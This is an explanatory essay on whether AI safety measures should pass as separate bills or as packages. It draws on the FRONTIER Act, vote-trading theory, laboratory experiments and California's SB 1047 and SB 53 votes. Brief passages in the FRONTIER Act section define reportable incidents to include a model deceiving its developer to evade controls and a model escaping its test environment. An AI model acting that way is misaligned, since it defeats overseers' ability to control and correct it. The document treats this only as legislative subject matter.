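# Passing AI safety laws one at a time or as a package deal

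## What are the measures, and what are the two ways of passing them?

AI safety laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to guard against serious harm and to let outsiders check that they do. Three duties come up often in debates over these laws. Incident reporting requires companies to tell a public body about serious safety failures within a set time. An evaluation requirement means that a model must be tested for dangerous capabilities or failures, by either the developer or an outside auditor. Compute disclosure requires companies to report how much computing power they used to train a model, or how much they hold in a computing cluster (a large group of linked processors).

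A legislature can vote on each AI safety measure separately, or it can combine them in one bill so that they pass or fail together. A member may support incident reporting but oppose outside audits, so how the measures are grouped can decide which ones become law.

### The three measures in one bill

On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House, after taking it from a much longer draft. It is not law, and its details may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan published an outline, but no bill text, of a revised version on 19 November. The July text is still the fullest example of how the measures fit together.

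The bill covers a company as a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. (The printed bill misprints the number as "10✖26"; the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives it correctly.) The bill then uses financial thresholds to sort these developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

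| Tier | Test, beyond the 10²⁶ line | Reporting | Outside evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | none | safety incidents, within 72 hours | none |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | also a summary of risks from internal use, roughly every three months | yearly audit by a third party |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | also a report on the findings of each outside assessment, within 30 days of receiving it | also a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

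*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident, and most of them don't require anyone to be injured. The first is someone accessing, stealing or altering a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) without authorization. The second is loss of control of the model. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

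The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The report goes to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations can cost up to $1 million per day. But the report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, plus anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and urges the sponsors to write that reading into the bill.

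The evaluation requirement is less direct. Large developers test their own models. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out its risk thresholds and how it checks whether a model has reached them, and it must publish the results when it releases a model. The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether a verifier runs its own tests on a model seems to depend on the methods in the plan it files for its licence. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so the bill does not require them to test at all.

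Under this scheme, the government does not test models before release. A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would introduce such testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy that any developer above a compute threshold would have to complete before release.

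The FRONTIER Act does not require compute disclosure. It uses compute only to decide who is covered. The public report on a new model must give its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, among other things, but no compute figure. The registration statement for large developers asks for names, addresses, owners and contacts. An outsider could infer from a filing that the company had crossed 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same 10²⁶ threshold in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did require companies with very large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they held, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A legislator who wants all three measures would therefore have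 to add compute disclosure to the FRONTIER Act or pass it separately.

### Two things that both get called a package

Politicians and reporters use "package" for two quite different arrangements.

A package deal can be a negotiated trade, in which each side accepts a measure it dislikes to gain one it wants more. Political scientists call this logrolling or vote trading. In AI policy, the trade usually proposed is safety duties in exchange for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Before a panel with the head of an industry association, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asked what industry would trade for preemption: "Audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections?"

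The other is a procedural bundle, in which the measures share a bill number and perhaps nothing else. The American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in April 2026, looks like one. Broadband Breakfast reports that it gathers more than 20 earlier proposals under six titles. A bundle saves time on the floor and gives its sponsors a single bill to promote.

One can tell a bundle from a trade by asking who would stop voting for the rest if one part were removed. If a bundle loses its title on AI research, most supporters of the other titles will probably stay. Removing preemption from a trade drives away the members who joined to get it, and the audits may then fail to pass. The same bill can contain both arrangements, and a bundle can become a trade during negotiations once a member notices that the sponsors need his vote.

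"Standalone" is just as ambiguous. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill. That is fair compared with the 269-page draft it came from, which also covered classrooms, research funding and job training. But the bill combines incident reporting, audits, emergency shutdown orders and preemption in one vote. In the stricter sense, a standalone bill deals with one measure or one narrow subject and comes to a vote by itself. Catastrophic risk is arguably a single subject, but the preemption clause still makes the FRONTIER Act look more like a package, since some members want the clause and not the duties, and others want the reverse.

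The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is a cleaner case because it has one main duty, which is that covered developers must report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. It requires no audits and sets no compute threshold. The Secretary decides by regulation which models pose enough risk to be covered. The list of reportable events is longer than in the FRONTIER Act and includes near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. Even this bill contains a concession to industry, since governments may not use the reported information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself.

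Moran also joined Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers shutdown powers and would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If Congress passed all three bills as introduced, one escaped model could require three reports to two departments, with three different deadlines. Separate bills therefore need some coordination too, even when legislators aren't trading anything.

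A shifting coalition is a majority whose members change from one measure to the next. In a chamber of 100 seats with parties of 40, 35 and 25, the first and second parties could pass incident reporting with 75 votes, the first and third an evaluation requirement with 65, and the second and third compute disclosure with 60. Each party loses once, and the three never have to agree on a whole programme. Standalone bills make this possible but don't guarantee it, because the same majority can pass every bill or none.

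There is a similar case in Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children. Many of the narrower bills had support from both parties, while the broader frameworks divided the parties over preemption and enforcement. At that stage, the bills were still a long way from becoming law.

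### How the voting rules treat small and large bills

The Speaker of the House first refers a bill to every committee whose subject it touches, and a committee can rewrite the bill, delay it or never take it up. This favours small bills, which have fewer committee chairs to satisfy. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as one bill. The FRONTIER Act by itself went to two, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The advantage shrinks after committee, because each bill then needs its own slot on the floor and the majority's leaders have few to give, which favours recombining the bills.

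The House can quickly pass bills that few members oppose by suspending the rules. This route allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and it requires two-thirds of those voting. Each added measure gives members another reason to vote no, so suspension suits short bills. Contested packages usually come up under a special rule, which sets the terms of debate. Both the rule and the bill need only a simple majority. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027. That is well over a simple majority but 31 short of the 290 votes that suspension requires when everyone votes.

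In the Senate a simple majority passes a bill, but sixty of the hundred senators must normally agree to end debate first. The Democrats hold 56 seats, so they need four more votes. This gives sponsors some reason to build packages, because each bill needs its own agreement to end debate, which often takes days, and the four missing votes may come only from senators who get something in the same bill.

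The Senate can also skip the procedure when no senator objects, which favors small bills. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes two contrasting cases from the same month. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, passed the Senate unanimously. A large funding package stalled there over its homeland security portion and moved only after the parties agreed to negotiate that portion separately.

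The presidential veto mostly favours packages. A president must sign or reject a bill whole, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With full attendance, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override. A president who dislikes outside audits gives up little by vetoing a bill that contains nothing else. He gives up more if the bill also contains a national standard, which the White House asked for in March 2026. But he may veto a whole package over one clause he cannot accept. A veto is also less of a threat to a small bill that has already won two-thirds of both chambers, provided its supporters vote the same way again. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan openings on AI but thinks divided government makes the scope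 and timing of any law uncertain.

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet stays in office only while parliament tolerates it. In many of these countries, the prime minister can declare a vote on a bill to be a vote of confidence in the government, a power with no American counterpart. If the bill fails, the government resigns or the country holds an election. The threat works best for large packages, especially budgets, because a party that dislikes part of a package may still prefer it to an election. Few prime ministers would risk their government over a bill about compute disclosure. If a vote is not a confidence vote, the government can lose it and stay in office, so a minority government (a cabinet whose parties hold fewer than half the seats) can look for a different partner on each bill.

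The main argument for separate bills is that each measure can pass without support for the others. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. On this view, tying them to a disputed measure would only hold them back.

The argument for a package is that some measures lack a majority on their own, and that the people they burden will want something in return. They will want it in the same bill, so that nobody can go back on the deal after the first vote. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan offered developers "a single, clear national standard" along with the new duties.

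## When does a package win votes that its parts would lose?

Suppose a legislature has three blocs, A, B and C, with equal numbers of votes. Each bloc badly wants one AI safety measure and mildly dislikes the other two. The table shows how much each bloc values each measure, with no law counted as zero.

| Bill | A | B | C | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | +3 | −1 | −1 | fails 1–2 |
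| Evaluation requirement | −1 | +3 | −1 | fails 1–2 |
| Compute disclosure | −1 | −1 | +3 | fails 1–2 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | passes 3–0 |

Nobody has changed their mind about any measure, and a majority still opposes each one. The package passes because each bloc has to weigh the measure it wants against the two it doesn't, whereas separate votes don't count how strongly each bloc cares. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book, Buchanan and Tullock argued that trading votes changes the result only where the minority feels more strongly than the majority. They thought such trades could leave both groups much better off. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, a mathematical preprint, takes a less favorable view of the gap between bundled and separate votes, and disputes the common claim that this gap is trivial or very rare.

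Whether a package passes depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose each of three blocs gains g from its own measure and loses c from each of the others. A bill with two measures then gives its two backers g − c each, and a bill with all three gives everyone g − 2c. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, both bills pass. If the loss rises to 2, any two measures still pass together by 2–1, but all three together fail 0–3, because every bloc would end at −1. So a sponsor who adds a measure to win one more bloc also adds a loss for every bloc that already supports the bill, and at some point the next addition makes the bill fail.

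### Why the deal needs a single final vote

The three-measure package beats having no law, but other combinations beat the package.

| What becomes law | A | B | C | What a majority would rather have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three measures (A, B and C) |
| All three measures | +1 | +1 | +1 | reporting and evaluation only (A and B) |
| Reporting and evaluation | +2 | +2 | −2 | reporting only (A and C) |
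| Reporting only | +3 | −1 | −1 | nothing (B and C) |

The last row leads back to the first, so whatever the legislature has agreed on, some majority would prefer something else. Political scientists call this a majority cycle, or the paradox of voting.

Now suppose the blocs promise to support each other's measures in three separate votes. When compute disclosure comes up last, A and B already have what they wanted, and each gains 1 by voting no. Disclosure fails, and C, which has voted for two measures it dislikes, ends at −2. C can foresee this, and B can foresee the same problem one vote earlier, since A has no selfish reason to support evaluations once incident reporting has passed. B therefore has no reason to support incident reporting at the start, and all three measures fail.

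With a single final vote, no bloc can keep its own measure while voting down the rest, so each chooses between +1 (the package passes) and 0 (it fails).

The package works only if nobody can amend it before the final vote. If legislators can amend it, A and B can strike compute disclosure, A and C can then strike the evaluation requirement, and the remaining bill fails because only A wants it. A would do better to stop after the first amendment, since the two-measure bill passes and gives it +2. The bigger risk for C is therefore that A and B pass a bill without compute disclosure, rather than that the whole package fails. In the U.S. House, the special rule for a contested bill can forbid floor amendments, which would protect C until the final vote, though a later legislature could still repeal C's part.

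Legislators do trade across separate votes, despite the risk. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, point out that when votes are recorded, each partner can see whether the other kept the bargain. Someone who expects to need the same partner next year has a reason to keep their word. Both sides also have a reason to hide the deal, so direct evidence of how often trades happen is scarce. Guerrero and Matter note that the incentive to trade is stronger when votes are close, which makes sense, because a promised vote matters little if the measure would pass or fail without it.

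### When the parts pass and the package fails

If every sign in the example is reversed, A loses 3 from incident reporting, B loses 3 from the evaluation requirement, and C loses 3 from compute disclosure. The other two gain 1 each from each measure, so every measure passes 2–1 on its own.

Each bloc gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 from the three laws, so all of them would have preferred to pass nothing, even though the result looks to a sponsor like a shifting coalition working well. A single bill with all three measures would have failed 0–3.

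*On division of the question* (Kadane, 1972) gives a version of this with money. Each of three measures taxes one voter a dollar and pays thirty cents to each of the other two. A majority favours each measure, but everyone is forty cents poorer if all three pass, so Kadane suggested that the committee might do best to adjourn.

He also thought that voters on state constitutions had preferences of roughly this shape, with most people mildly in favour of reform and a few people strongly against some particular provision. A package lets all those opponents vote no together, while separate questions divide them. He compared the results from nine U.S. states that put revisions to their voters between 1967 and 1969:

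- California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island each submitted a single package. The voters rejected all five.
- Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania submitted theirs in parts, 37 in total. The voters approved 35.

The difference is striking, but it comes from only nine states, and nobody assigned them to a method at random. A state with an unpopular convention might also have been more likely to risk a single vote. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone regretted the reforms that passed in parts. Intense opposition can defeat a package even if the reforms aren't bad overall. If the opposing bloc lost only 1.5 from each measure and the others gained 1 each, every bloc would gain 0.5 from all three.

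Joining measures helps a sponsor when each has a few keen supporters and many mild opponents, while splitting them helps when each has a few fierce opponents and many mild supporters. The case for splitting assumes that the fierce opponents differ from one measure to the next. That may not hold for AI rules, since the same few companies would have to report incidents, pay for audits and disclose their compute. If one bloc represents those companies and loses 3 from every measure, while the other two blocs gain 1 from each, the measures pass 2–1 whether they are voted on separately or together. Packaging then changes nothing unless the bill also offers the companies something they want.

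### What vote-trading theory adds

In these examples, a bloc's view of one measure doesn't depend on whether another passes. Theorists call such preferences separable. Kadane proved that if preferences are separable and one outcome beats every other in a majority vote, it is the outcome of voting on each measure by itself. If no outcome beats all the others, a cycle of outcomes beats everything outside it, and the measure-by-measure outcome is in that cycle.

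For yes-or-no measures with separable preferences, only the measure-by-measure outcome can beat every other outcome in a majority vote. Any other outcome goes against what a majority wants on at least one measure. If only that measure is changed to suit the majority, the same majority prefers the new outcome because preferences are separable, so the original outcome loses to it.

In the first example, voting on each measure separately passes no law. All three blocs prefer the package to no law, so no outcome beats all the others and the cycle in the table was unavoidable.

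Kadane also showed that if amendments to a package can change only one measure at a time, and members vote for what they prefer at each step, the measure-by-measure outcome is the only one that no amendment can defeat. For A, B and C, amendments could therefore remove all three measures from the package.

Peter Bernholz applied a similar argument to vote trading in 1973. *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (Miller 1977) summarises his result for two yes-or-no measures and voters with separable preferences. Bernholz proved that a majority can gain by trading votes, instead of voting on each measure separately, only if majority preferences cycle. A sponsor who wins with a package whose parts would have lost should therefore expect some other majority to want to reopen it.

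Vote trading and cycles do not always occur together. Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975), claimed to have proved that they do, but Miller shows that the claim fails in legislatures with more than three members. Schwartz, in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (1977), reached a related conclusion with a more general model. If there is an outcome that no winning coalition would swap for another, separate votes without trading will reach it, but vote trading can lead the legislature away from it.

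Miller gives an example with five members and two bills. Two members want the first bill, two others want the second, and the fifth wants neither, so both bills fail 2–3. One supporter of each bill then promises to vote for the other's, and both bills pass 3–2. The two traders prefer this outcome, but the other three members would rather have neither bill than both. If the two bills had been put to a single vote and everyone had voted honestly, the package would have failed 2–3. Trading votes across separate bills can therefore pass laws that an honest vote on the package would reject, so standalone bills are not necessarily free of deals.

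Miller takes the conditions for a trade like this from Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). The two members must be on opposite sides of two measures, with each winning on one and losing on the other. Each must care more about the measure it is losing and hold the deciding vote on the measure it is winning. A and B meet all of these conditions on incident reporting and evaluations.

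Riker and Brams were mainly interested in the members outside the trade. They showed that trades that each benefit both traders can leave everybody worse off once everybody trades. This happens in the worked example if the loss rises from 1 to 2 and each bloc has two favourite measures instead of one. A and B exchange support for one measure each, so each gains 3 − 2 = 1 and C loses 4. B and C then do the same with two other measures, and A and C with the last two. Each bloc gains 1 from each of its two trades and loses 4 from the trade between the other two, so everyone ends at −2.

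No bloc can protect itself by refusing to trade, because it would lose its own gains and still be harmed by the others' deal. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society but systematic trading may not. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the same problem can arise even when every measure needs unanimous support.

Trading AI safety measures would not necessarily make everyone worse off. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, the same three trades leave each bloc at 2 + 2 − 2 = +2. The outcome depends on whether a typical measure helps its supporters more than it harms everyone else, and that depends on the particular measure.

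### When one measure changes the value of another

Miller calls the separability assumption "quite restrictive and in many cases quite implausible", and it looks doubtful for AI rules too. A member might think an evaluation requirement is pointless if nobody knows which companies are training large models, but support it once compute disclosure provides that information.

Suppose B thinks this way. On its own, the evaluation requirement is worth +1 to A and −1 to each of B and C, but it is worth +1 to B once disclosure is law. Disclosure is worth +1 to A, +1 to B and −1 to C. Each bloc votes on the current proposal without considering later votes.

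The order of the votes changes how many laws pass, even though the members and their opinions stay the same. If disclosure comes first, A and B pass it 2–1. B then wants evaluations, so A and B pass those too. If evaluations come first, B votes no and they fail 1–2. Disclosure then passes, and B would now support evaluations, but that vote has already taken place.

The order stops mattering if B expects the disclosure vote to succeed. B has good reason to expect this, since A and B both want disclosure whether or not the evaluation requirement passes. B then values the evaluation requirement at +1 even before the disclosure vote, and votes for it.

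B can support evaluations without being certain that disclosure will become law. Let p be the probability that it does. If B helps pass evaluations, it gets +2 when disclosure follows and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 3p − 1. If B votes evaluations down, it gets +1 when disclosure passes and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. Passing evaluations is therefore better for B when p is above one half. A majority for disclosure in one chamber isn't enough to make B confident, because the bill could still fail in the other chamber, run out of floor time or be vetoed.

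One remedy is to put both measures in one bill, which A and B would pass 2–1. Another is to pass evaluations separately with a clause that delays them until disclosure takes effect, so that B never has to live with evaluations alone. (Laws that come years apart raise further problems, because the first law can change who has influence over the next.)

Miller also has an example in which a group loses by holding out for its favourite result. It has three groups of equal size and two bills, which can stand in for evaluations and disclosure. The groups rank the outcomes like this:

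| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | both | neither | disclosure only | evaluations only |
| Group 2 | disclosure only | both | neither | evaluations only |
| Group 3 | neither | both | evaluations only | disclosure only |

The groups vote on evaluations first. Group 2 would like disclosure without evaluations, so it joins group 3 in voting evaluations down. Group 1 wanted disclosure only alongside evaluations, so it then joins group 3 in voting against disclosure, and nothing passes. If group 2 had looked ahead, it would have voted for evaluations. Disclosure would then have passed unanimously, giving group 2 its second choice instead of its third.

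In Miller's example, passing both bills would beat every other outcome in a majority vote, and majority preferences don't cycle. The legislature misses this outcome only because group 2 doesn't think one vote ahead. A package would have passed without any trade or concession. So when measures depend on each other, there is a case for combining them even if no one needs a concession in exchange for their vote.

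### The power to split and join measures

The discussion so far has taken the contents of each bill as given. In practice somebody decides what goes into each bill, and that person can sometimes pass measures that no majority wants.

Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, study a proposer who wants to pass a list of policies and writes all the bills herself. The legislators can only vote yes or no. Their main example has the same shape as the one here, except that each voter gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the others. (Their policies are education, gun control and taxes.)

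Translated to AI safety, every measure fails alone, and all three together fail 0–3. The proposer can join two and pass them 2–1, but then she has nothing left to offer for the last one. She does better by cutting each measure in half first, say by covering half of the developers in one bill and the rest in another. She then writes three bills:

- Half of incident reporting and half of the evaluation requirement. A and B gain 0.5 each, C loses 2, and the bill passes 2–1.
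- The other half of incident reporting and half of compute disclosure, which A and C pass.
- The remaining halves of evaluations and disclosure, which B and C pass.

All three measures are now law in full. Each bloc has gained 0.5 twice and lost 2 once, so each ends at −1, a result that all of them would have rejected in a single vote. The blocs would like to agree in advance to vote everything down, but the two that gain from the next bill always have a reason to break the agreement.

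Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result. Suppose a majority opposes the proposer's full list but would accept some part of it. Under simple majority rule, once the proposer has finished, a majority of legislators are no better off than if nothing had passed, and may be worse off. (If bills need more than a simple majority to pass, the result covers only a group just large enough to block a bill, which can be a minority.) The intuition is that if a majority were still clearly gaining, the proposer could have added more of what she wanted. With the original numbers, a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, all three blocs like the full list, so she can just put it in one bill.

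In this model, legislators can be safer with one big bill than with several small ones, even though small bills are easier to read and reject. If all legislators rank the policies in the same order and disagree only about how much they like or dislike them, limiting the proposer to one bill leaves every legislator at least as well off. With several bills, she can aim each one at a different majority.

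A, B and C don't rank the measures in the same order, though. The proposer's best single bill contains two measures in full and half of the third. If she picks reporting and evaluations as the full ones, A and B break even, which is enough for a yes vote in this model, and C ends at −2.5. The limit then leaves A and B better off than they were under the three sliced bills, and C worse off.

The model gives the proposer more power than most real sponsors have, because she faces no amendments or rival bills. It also assumes that half a measure gives everyone exactly half of its gains and losses. This is hard to believe for some AI rules. Half of a compute-disclosure law might be nearly useless if it leaves out the developers that people worry about. Still, legislators already divide AI measures to a limited extent when they choose revenue thresholds or a list of reportable incidents, and each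 choice can win different votes.

A chair who can't rewrite the bills may still control when voting stops. If a chair from bloc A starts with the three-measure package, allows one amendment and then calls the final vote, the legislature passes incident reporting and evaluations. If she allows a second amendment, the bill shrinks to incident reporting and fails, even though the members' preferences are the same.

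### Vote trading in the laboratory

These theories are hard to test in real legislatures because vote traders keep quiet and nobody can see how much a member values a bill. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the values themselves. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) reports an experiment with 85 university students in six sessions. The students used computers and decided in committees of five on two or three proposals at a time. Each student would earn a set number of points if a proposal went their way, and everyone could see everyone else's point values.

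Each student began with one vote on each proposal. For two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, students could offer a vote on one proposal in return for a vote on another. If someone accepted, the student who made the offer saw how the trade would change the results before confirming it. This step was needed because a trade's effect depends on the partner. Students backed out of about a third of the accepted offers. When trading closed, the computer cast each vote the way its holder preferred.

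Casella and Palfrey called a distribution of votes stable if no two people could make a further trade that would benefit both. They had proved that trading must reach a stable distribution if every trade involves two people and benefits both, and if nobody adds votes that don't affect the result. Riker and Brams had feared that trading could cycle endlessly. It can't under these conditions, because each trade moves votes to people who care more about them. Each trade therefore raises the sum of all votes, weighted by how much each holder cares about that proposal, and this sum can't rise forever because the number of votes is finite. Casella and Palfrey (2019) later proved in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* that a stable distribution also always exists for larger trading coalitions, as long as preferences are separable.

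This is consistent with the cycle among A, B and C because the students were trading actual ballots. Suppose A gives B its ballot on evaluations and gets B's ballot on incident reporting. A now holds two of the three ballots on reporting, and B holds two of the three on evaluations, so both measures pass. C would like to help A drop evaluations, but A has no ballot on evaluations left to use against B. The cycle stops with two measures passed and C at −2. If A and B had traded promises instead, A could still switch sides.

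In the experiment, trading ended at a stable point in 76% of rounds with two proposals and in 64% of rounds in each of the two set-ups with three proposals. More than 80% of rounds ended at most one trade away from a stable point. Simulated committees that traded at random did worse. The theory also predicted who would gain votes on each proposal and who would give them away. In all 29 cases where it predicted a change, students' vote holdings moved in the predicted direction on average.

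The theory predicted the individual trades less well. Many didn't immediately benefit both partners, and instead gave students spare votes on the proposals they cared about most, perhaps as insurance. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021), the published version of the study, also reports that the theory predicted where votes ended up well, but was weaker at predicting the trades that moved them there.

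The experiment gives more reason to expect enforceable deals on AI legislation to work than promises. The students couldn't break a trade because they gave up the ballots they traded. Members of Congress can't hand over their ballots, so the closest substitute is a single bill with one final vote. Casella and Palfrey also tested whether the students chose trades with all later trades in mind, and the data clearly rejected this. Legislators have more practice, and they have staff to count votes. But if they plan ahead no better than the students did, a sponsor who needs B's vote would be unwise to bring up evaluations first and count on B to foresee that disclosure will pass.

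## Which measures have US states passed, and with what majorities?

California's legislature passed a large AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and a smaller one, SB 53, in 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. New York and Illinois now have AI safety laws too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires outside audits.

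The votes in California's legislature only partly support treating the state as an experiment on the size of bills, even though the sponsor and the governor stayed the same. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives roughly this account, in which a broad bill drew criticism for "heavy-handed mandates" and a strategic shift followed.

### What California dropped and what it kept

The table compares the two final bills, based on the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

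| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | written protocol before training starts, open to the Attorney General | published framework, for large developers only |
| Release of risky models | banned if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | no ban |
| Shutdown | developer must be able to shut the model down fully | none |
| Outside audit | yearly from 2026 | none |
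| Incident reporting | to the Attorney General | to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Computing clusters | operators must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | none |
| New regulator | a Board of Frontier Models | none |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute | yes | yes |

The Attorney General could sue under either bill, but for different violations. Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if it had completed all the required paperwork. SB 53 mostly penalises a company for failing to publish, to report, or to keep its promises.

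The rule on computing clusters would have required operators to find out whether a customer was planning a large training run. It was not quite compute disclosure, because it covered operators' own policies and procedures rather than regular reports to the state.

SB 53 is also broader than its reputation suggests, and it counts as a package under the definitions used so far. It combines incident reporting with published frameworks, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and it requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. It also overrides rules that cities and counties have adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which is a small version of the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act.

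SB 53 began as a drastically reduced version of Wiener's SB 1047. In March 2025 it contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and a Senate committee recorded no opposition. Wiener added the duties on transparency and incident reporting in the summer. One version also restored SB 1047's requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed it, apparently in early September.

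### Who voted for the two bills

A California bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, no matter how many members are present, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

SB 1047 first passed the Senate 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly amended it and passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). For SB 53, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists 37–0 in the Senate in May 2025, 59–7 in the Assembly on 12 September, and 29–8 in the final Senate vote. (Some early reports have lower Assembly totals. Fortune (2024) gave 41–9 for SB 1047, and Fisher Phillips gave 45–7 for SB 53. Both counts were provisional.)

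In the Senate, the final version of SB 53, the smaller bill, did about as well as the final version of the larger one. In the Assembly, SB 53 received eleven more yes votes and nine fewer no votes.

Some of that gain came from members who changed their minds. Twelve of the 16 members who opposed SB 1047 were still in the Assembly a year later, and five of them voted for SB 53: the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, and the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia. Irwin changed sides twice. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists her as one of eight Democrats who voted for SB 1047 in committee in June 2024, but she voted against it on the floor that August.

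Turnover mattered just as much. The names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) can be matched with the list of SB 53's supporters in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Of the 59 members who voted for SB 53:

- 31 had voted for SB 1047
- five had voted against it
- four had not voted on it
- 19 had joined the Assembly since.

Fourteen of SB 1047's supporters had left the Assembly by the SB 53 vote, so turnover added a net five votes, the same number as changes of side added. Three other supporters of SB 1047 were still in the Assembly but did not vote for SB 53.

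The Senate offers a cleaner comparison, because it voted on two versions of SB 53 within four months. All ten Republican senators supported the May version, going by the names in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The September version added the bill's duties on developers, and eight senators voted against it. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of those eight must have supported the May version. Adding the duties lost SB 53 some votes, but it still passed by a wide margin.

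Senators can also more easily support a bill in an early vote, since it has to return for a final vote if the Assembly amends it. Support for SB 1047 also fell between its two Senate votes, from 32–1 to 30–9, even though Wiener was amending it to meet objections. So part of the drop for SB 53 may have come from senators paying closer attention to a bill that was about to reach the governor.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 comfortably, by 48–16, but the vote was unusually divided for that chamber. On the same day it voted 73–0 for SB 942, a bill requiring large providers of generative AI to help people identify AI-made content. Most other bills on the surrounding pages of the journal also had no recorded opposition.

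### Did the smaller bill change the governor's mind?

The legislature passed both bills, so SB 53 did not need to be smaller to win a majority there. The outcomes differed because Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the larger bill.

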